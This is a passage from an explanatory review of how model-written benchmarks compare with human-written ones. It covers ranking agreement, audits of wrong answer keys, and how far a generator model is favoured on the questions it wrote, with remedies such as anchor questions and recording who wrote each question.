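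More recent models show a similar pattern on a very different task. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) had models mark mathematics competition proofs from an expert-graded set and a synthetic one. The models' marks agreed with the stored marks slightly better on the synthetic set, by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Results on the two sets correlated at 0.89. DeepSeek V4 Flash in its thinking mode was an exception, doing markedly worse on the synthetic proofs.

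### Search queries

Search engines offer another test, because developers have long compared them by running the same queries through each one. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, added model-written queries to an annual passage-search competition. GPT-4 and the small model T5 each wrote queries from sample passages. Expert assessors kept 31 of these 97 queries, removing those that looked unreasonable or had too many or too few relevant passages. The competition also supplied 51 real queries.

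Kendall's correlation between the rankings of 31 search systems on real and synthetic queries was 0.82, which means about 43 of the 465 pairs of systems swapped order. The systems scored higher on the synthetic queries regardless of which language model they used, so the synthetic queries again preserved the rankings better than the scores.

That result depended on human experts deciding which passages were relevant to each query. When Rahmani and colleagues instead counted only the passage from which the model had written the query, the correlation fell to 0.16 and almost 200 pairs of systems changed places, probably because systems got no credit for finding other passages that answered the query equally well. When GPT-4 judged relevance, the correlation was 0.86. All three benchmarks used the same queries, so people who read only the queries, as in an origin-guessing experiment, could not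 tell the benchmarks apart.

Synthetic questions work less well for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search for passages and also use a language model to write an answer from them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared about 100 human questions with 100 from GPT-4o on each of four document collections. Two collections were public. The other two belonged to a software company, and their human questions came from real users.

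They first compared four versions of a system that differed only in search settings, such as whether it retrieved one, five or ten passages. The versions ranked similarly on the two kinds of question. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the collections, was 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and 0.67 when they compared meaning. With four versions, a correlation of 0.67 means one pair is out of order. A random order would do at least that well one time in six on a single collection, but would be unlikely to do so on all four collections.

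Van Elburg and colleagues then kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models that wrote the answers. Agreement between results on human-written and synthetic questions was low, and sometimes negative, for many combinations of collection and scoring method. They point out that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, while people often asked vague ones. Retrieving more passages generally helps with either kind of question, but models that write in different styles may gain or lose more from a change in the questions. GPT-4o, one of the five, may also have benefited from questions it wrote.

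The disagreement between the two benchmarks may come partly from the human-written one. For the company's two collections, experts produced the reference answers by correcting an existing chatbot's answers. A scoring method that rewards word overlap could therefore favour models that write like that chatbot. When the benchmarks rank models differently, it is unclear which ranking is more accurate.

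Machine-written documents can also introduce error. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for bibliographic tasks with an entirely machine-written corpus, warns that neural search systems rank model-written text well above equivalent human-written text, which could affect its own rankings by an unknown amount.

### What people actually ask

A synthetic query can be sensible even if hardly anyone would ask it. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Kucia and Gawlik also asked students what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 different queries from 89 of them.

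The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and covered 165 sources. The students' queries averaged 6.8 words, and many were as short as "Timetable?". Only 165 of the students' queries had an answer on a fixed page. These involved 53 sources, and the academic calendar accounted for a quarter of the 165 queries.

This concentration makes some scores misleading. Kucia and Gawlik counted how often the right source appeared among the first five results. A program that ignores the query and always returns the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the students' queries and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. The best of their three real search systems also scored 0.545 on the students' queries. (The comparison flatters the fixed list a little, because choosing the five pages requires knowing in advance what students will ask.)

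On the synthetic questions, the same three systems scored between 0.82 and 0.90, which is 29 to 37 points higher. The different mix of topics explains only part of this gap, which remained after Kucia and Gawlik adjusted for topic and appeared in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared.

The top-ranked system also differed between the synthetic questions and the students' queries. On the synthetic questions, a hybrid that combined search by meaning with keyword matching came first with 0.896, ahead of the same software without keyword matching at 0.849. On the students' queries, the hybrid scored 0.527 and the version without keyword matching scored 0.545. The difference is only three queries out of 165, so it doesn't show that the hybrid is worse, but the hybrid's lead of nearly five points had disappeared. Short queries contain few words for keyword matching to use. The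 hybrid was also slower, taking 2.7 seconds per query compared with 1.6.

The students' queries only approximate real use, since people may write more tersely in a survey than to a chatbot. The comparison left out nearly half of the queries because they needed live information or personal details, or were too vague. A chatbot should decline such queries or pass them on. The synthetic set didn't test this, because every question in it came from a document that contained the answer.

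### When the order holds

The table lists the main comparisons. The rank correlations for CondaQA and DROP come from the scores of the five models above.

| Comparison | Systems compared | Agreement on order | Scores on the model-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | 5 models | −0.30 (Spearman) | 7 points higher |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | 5 models | 1.00 (Spearman) | 21 points higher |
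| *YourBench*, average of 7 subjects | 8 models | 1.00 (Spearman) | Lower overall, higher in 3 subjects |
| Majurski and Matuszek, average of 12 datasets | 13 models | 0.91 (Spearman) | Slightly higher |
| Rahmani and colleagues | 31 search systems | 0.82 (Kendall) | Higher |
| Van Elburg and colleagues, search settings | 4 versions of one system | 0.67–0.84 on most measures (Kendall) | Higher |
| Van Elburg and colleagues, answering model | 5 models | Often low, sometimes negative (Kendall) | Higher |
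| Kucia and Gawlik | 3 search systems | Different winner | 29–37 points higher |

Much of the variation in agreement probably reflects how far apart the systems were to begin with. Suppose two sets of questions measure exactly the same ability. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e the standard error that comes from having a limited number of questions. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation between scores on the two sets is

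r = s² / (s² + e²)

With 59 questions and scores near 80%, e is about 5.2 points. For models as unequal as *YourBench*'s, with s around 10, the formula gives 0.79. For closely matched models with s = 3, it gives 0.25. With 1,000 questions, e falls to 1.3 and the correlation for the closely matched models rises to 0.85. (These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because models tend to miss the same questions, and errors that they share don't affect their order.)

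A low correlation between human-written and model-written benchmarks is weak evidence that authorship matters if it comes from a few similar models, and a high one is easy to get when the models differ widely in ability. A fairer standard would be the correlation between two human-written sets of the same size. If that were 0.85, almost nothing would be lost by using a model-written set that correlated with a human-written one at 0.82.

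This matters most at the top of a ranking, where buyers and developers usually want to distinguish between closely ranked models. Majurski and Matuszek warn that their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models. All the models in *YourBench*'s comparison are long out of date, and its perfect correlation doesn't show that a replica could distinguish between today's leading models.

Agreement also seems to depend on the kind of task. It was good when questions asked for facts in a document, or when the systems differed only in how many passages they retrieved. It was worse when the difficulty lay in how a person had phrased the question, as with CondaQA's implied negations or users' vague requests. Generators tend to write clear, self-contained questions, and benchmark builders' filters reinforce this. Gill and colleagues suspect that their prompts, which split the task into small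 steps and checked each one, made the questions more valid but also easier.

Source documents limit what questions can be about, but they don't determine how hard the questions are or how often people would ask them. *YourBench*'s social science replica was generated from relevant Wikipedia pages, yet it was about 36 points harder than the original. Kucia and Gawlik generated synthetic questions from the same pages their chatbot used, but only 8% of them were about class schedules, compared with 27% of the questions students asked. A benchmark builder who knows the real proportions can specify them in the prompt or weight the questions afterwards. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries, which would be enough to reveal a mismatch that large.

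Someone who needs the models' score levels as well as their ranking could try to convert scores from one set to the other, as testing companies do with equating, but a fixed correction isn't reliable here, as with the exam questions. Subtracting the average gap of 21 points from the generated DROP scores would leave each of the five models within about 4 points of its human-written score, but the same method on CondaQA would leave GPT-4o 7 points too high. In *YourBench*, the correction would have to change sign between social science and anatomy. Any conversion also requires a human-written set on the same subject on which several models have already been tested, and many benchmark builders generate questions because they don't have one.

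## Wrong answer keys and questions that favour the model that wrote them

When models score differently on human-written and model-written questions, the gap alone doesn't show which set is flawed. The model-written set may have wrong answer keys, or its questions may favour the model that wrote them. Readers can easily miss both faults, because a wrong key doesn't change the wording of a question, and a question that is unusually easy for one model can look ordinary to a person.

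### Audits of answer keys

A good way to check a key is to have people answer the question before they see it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, did this for a benchmark that GPT-4.1 writes from the previous day's news. Four doctoral students in computer science each took 25 multiple-choice questions. They guessed the answers, read the articles and answered again, and only then saw the key. Only 10 of their 100 guesses were right, but after reading the articles they chose the keyed answer every time. With 100 independent questions, that makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely. (The limit is a little higher here, because each student's questions came from only five articles.)

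The students then judged whether the article exactly supported each key, and they accepted 88 of the 100. One student made all 12 rejections despite having just chosen the same answers, so approving a key is evidently a different task from answering the question. The student later blamed the rejections on confusion about the article's date.

Another four students judged the wording of 200 questions. They found 92% clear, but only 66% both clear and fresh. A fresh question is one that a model would need that day's news to answer. "When was George Foreman born?" has a definite answer, but it doesn't test knowledge of recent events, which OKBench is meant to measure. The judges also disagreed a lot. One rejected 4 of 60 questions as not fresh, and another rejected 26. Of the 40 questions that two students judged, none was called ambiguous by both.

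Experts at the UK Health Security Agency had similar trouble agreeing. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 15,666 seven-option questions from government health guidance. They removed the roughly 8% that an older Llama model flagged as possibly invalid. Experts then reviewed 800 of the 8,090 questions in the final benchmark and estimated that 5.5% were still invalid (95% interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

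Before that, two experts had labelled 150 questions from an early version of the system. They agreed on 81%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. Most of the questions were valid, so the two would have agreed on about 69% by chance. They found it hard to decide when a tempting wrong option was as good as the keyed answer. Having such an option was also the most common fault in the final benchmark, but it has a limited effect on scores. Models chose the keyed answer on 60% of the invalid questions, compared with the 14% expected from random guessing. Harris and colleagues therefore put the highest achievable score at about 97%.

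Error rates also depend on which model writes the questions. In *BenchBench*, automatic checks rejected 3.5% of the questions from GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those from Qwen3-Next 80B.

The language of the test matters too. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) sampled items from 12 benchmarks used to test models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers labelled each item as valid, flawed (a spelling mistake, for example) or severely flawed (a wrong answer, for example). Machine-translated sets did worst. The raters accepted none of 250 items from a translation of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In two machine translations of the science test ARC, 20% and 55% of the items were valid. The better one replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson.

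The audit also included two question sets that models had written from Icelandic Wikipedia. Fewer than half the sampled questions in MultiWikiQA, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, were valid. One question asks which couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal, whom the source article never mentions. IcelandicQA, written by GPT-4o, was much better, probably because people had checked and corrected it, although the difference in models may also have contributed.

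Human involvement did not guarantee quality. Belebele, a reading test, was reportedly translated only by people, but one of its answer options gives the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the bird. By contrast, the raters found no severe flaws in their sample of WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted.

The labels combine bad Icelandic with wrong answers, so these percentages aren't rates of wrong keys. A model may still answer a clumsily worded question correctly. The raters also knew that some of the sets were synthetic, which may have made them stricter. Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure whether the flaws changed any model's rank.

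### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose 20 of the pump benchmark's 200 four-option questions (10%) have a wrong key, so that a perfect model scores 90%.

If the errors have nothing to do with what models find difficult, they mostly shrink the gaps between models. A model that misses a miskeyed question has a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong option that the key marks as correct. Its expected score is therefore

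0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)/3

where p is the share of questions it truly answers correctly. Models with true accuracies of 96% and 93% would score 86.5% and 83.9% on average, so the better one would usually stay ahead.

The order can reverse if one model makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the generator forgot about the sand in all 20 miskeyed questions, and model B forgets about it in six of them:

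| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 180 questions with right keys | 172 | 172 |
| Correct answers on the 20 questions with wrong keys | 20 | 14 |
| True accuracy | 96% | 93% |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 6 |
| Score | 86% | 89% |

Model B gains a point for each mistake, and A goes from three points ahead to three points behind. The generator could benefit even more. If it repeats all 20 of its own mistakes and gets everything else right, it scores 100%, ten points more than a model that answers every question correctly.

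### Faulty questions in human-written benchmarks

People write faulty questions too. Stanford AI Lab describes an analysis of GSM8K, a human-written set of grade-school math problems, in which reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. That is more than the 5.5% that experts found in the UK health benchmark.

The two figures measure different things, however. Stanford's "invalid" category includes grading faults, such as software that rejects "$4.00" because the key is "4". When reviewers looked closely at the first 100 questions, they found problems with about 30: 28 grading faults, one ambiguous question and one wrong key. GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that people often write wrong keys, but better evidence that faults can distort a ranking, whoever wrote the questions. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the revision and second after it.

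The Stanford group looks for faulty questions in the pattern of models' answers. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If the questions measure a common ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get another right. Two of the group's statistics check this for pairs of questions. A third measures discrimination, which can turn negative when the answer key is wrong, as it did for the pump question. An expert reviews any question with negative values.

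The method uses only the answers, so it works the same way on a professor's typo and a generator's arithmetic mistake. The group tried it on nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, the experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. No single statistic found every faulty question.

But the method depends on strong models answering correctly. If most of them make the same mistake as the generator, a question with a wrong key looks sound, and a model that works out the right answer looks like the exception. Model-written benchmarks may be especially vulnerable to this, because the generator and the models being tested were often trained on similar text.

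### How a generator can gain an advantage

Even if the answer key has no errors, a model may write questions that are easy for it to answer. Its questions can cover only things it has some information about, and models trained on similar text will tend to have the same information. It may also word the questions and options in ways that make the questions easier for it to answer.

A model that writes a question and its answer together may also avoid material it can't handle. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found evidence of this in translation. They had models write test passages in languages with little online text, either alone or together with an English translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's passages in Bemba, a Zambian language, were much easier to translate when it wrote both at once, with the translation error falling from 8.49 to 2.73. Models that generate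 benchmarks usually write the question and the key together, so they may have the same tendency.

Striking evidence that models share habits comes from questions with no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and label one option as correct. The same 13 models then answered all 4,420 questions in new conversations. Excluding refusals, they chose the "correct" option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models tended to do best on questions written by themselves or by other models from the same developer.

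In a second version, also with 4,420 questions, the question writer first made up a paragraph about the concept and then wrote a question from it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet they chose the writer's answer 86% of the time. The correct option was often the longest, which was one clue, but always choosing the longest would have scored less than 86%.

The researchers also tried 340 of the questions themselves. They got about 35% right on questions written directly and 55% on those written from a paragraph, but noticed no difference between the two kinds. So people can miss a difference between questions even when it affects how easily they guess the answers.

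The 13 models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But benchmarks built from documents use much the same procedure as the second version, with a real passage in place of the invented one. A high score on such a benchmark could partly reflect skill at guessing what a language model would write. That skill would help models from every family, so comparing the generator's score with other models' scores wouldn't reveal it.

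### How large the advantage is

An early study by Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (2024), found that smaller models did better on test data they had written, while larger ones did not. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally did better on their own benchmarks in both tasks it studied. In Auto-Arena, each of the two models also did slightly better on its own questions, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

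Xu and colleagues separated the advantage of writing a test from that of scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in each of four languages, and all three translated them into English. When independent software scored the translations, writing the test improved a model's average rank among the three by 0.09 to 0.24 places. When the model that wrote the test also scored the translations, the improvement was 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

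The advantage seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. It nearly disappeared for translation out of English. It was also close to zero for Gemini and Claude on general chatbot prompts in English and Korean, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. In the less common languages, each model's passages were repetitive in their own way. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the passages reduced the advantage for all three models.

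Search engines show a similar pattern, and the clearest evidence again comes from marking. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) returned to the passage-search competition from Rahmani's 2024 study. They report that systems built on GPT models did unusually well on queries written by GPT-4, but they base this on graphs of results for only 18 such queries. They also used a regression to test whether GPT-4 favours GPT-based systems when it judges which passages are relevant, and found a small effect on one measure of search quality and no significant effect on the other.

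Measurements from 2026 mostly find that models have little advantage, on average, on questions written by their own family. Such measurements can be misleading if they only compare a model's score on its family's questions with its score on the rest. For example, a model might score 80% on its family's questions and 70% on the others. If unrelated models also score ten points higher on the first group, that family just writes easier questions.

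*DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, is a good example of how to handle this bias. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each generated 684 candidate tasks. *DevBench* then used a regression to estimate whether models did better on tasks generated by a model from the same developer, controlling for the strength of each tested model and the difficulty of each generator's tasks. The effect was small and not statistically significant.

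*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) also reports almost no advantage for the model that wrote the questions, in a test that asks models to find the odd part of a text. Four model families each wrote a version of the test, and none came top on the version it wrote. But this would happen about 32% of the time if every family were equally likely to come top on each version. *BenchBench* found family effects that were usually modest, but it compared each model's scores on different questions without adjusting for difficulty.

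An average near zero can hide large differences for individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), where AI agents use online tools, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family than on other tasks. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 28.2 points higher and GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher (71.9% against 46.4%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower. These gaps may partly reflect how hard each family's tasks were for all models. Whatever the cause, the mix of tasks affected the ranking. GLM-5.1 came second overall with 50.3%, but without its own family's tasks it would have been level with the third-placed model.

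*RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge conversations, tested whether its questions favour the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 wrote the published version, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller parallel set, which nobody audited. Each model had an advantage on the set it wrote, but the other models' ranks barely changed between the two sets.

### Remedies

Using several generators reduces each one's advantage. If a model gains eight points on its own questions and wrote a quarter of the benchmark, its overall score rises by two points. A second generator also provides a check like the one in *RankJudge*. But adding generators doesn't remove habits that all language models share, such as those Zhou and colleagues found.

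Benchmark builders can also leave questions written by a model's own family out of that model's score. When *DynamicMCPBench* did this, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the old one, although GLM-5.1 was no longer clearly second. Models then take slightly different tests, so the builder has to adjust for difficulty. Excluding the generator's whole family from the ranking avoids this problem, but the best generators often come from the developers whose models people most want to compare.

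The most direct way to catch wrong keys is to have people answer the questions without seeing the key, as in *OKBench*. This works best with experts, and it is expensive. Gill and colleagues paid about $1.40 per answer for their reading tests. At that rate, three answers to each of the 8,090 questions in the UK health benchmark would cost about $34,000, and experts would cost more. It would be cheaper to check only a random sample, to estimate the error rate, and the questions with suspicious response patterns. The suspicious questions can't be used for the estimate because they are chosen for being likely to be wrong.

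A fixed set of human-written questions can serve as anchors, which every model answers alongside the generated questions. Suppose the model that wrote the generated questions scores 85% on them and 75% on the anchors, while unrelated models average 80% and 76%. Its score is ten points higher on the generated questions, compared with four points for the other models, which suggests a six-point advantage. But with 1,000 generated questions and 200 anchors, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about six points. With 1,000 anchors, it falls to about 3.5. Anchors can also reveal an advantage that all models share, but only if people wrote them to the same specification and at a similar difficulty. Otherwise, models may score higher on the generated questions just because those questions are easier.

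All these checks require a record of who or what wrote each question. Li and colleagues give each release of their benchmark a signature with the generator's exact version, its settings and the date. *DynamicMCPBench* could recalculate its ranking only because it had recorded which model family wrote each task.

Harris and colleagues mark the model that wrote the questions with an asterisk in their results, so readers can look for signs that the questions favour it. That model, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote the answer options. It scored 87% on multiple choice and 40% when it had to answer in its own words. Phi-4 14B, a Microsoft model that had no part in writing the questions or options, fell by the same 47 points, from 86% to 39%, so Llama's drop is weak evidence that it recognised its own correct options.
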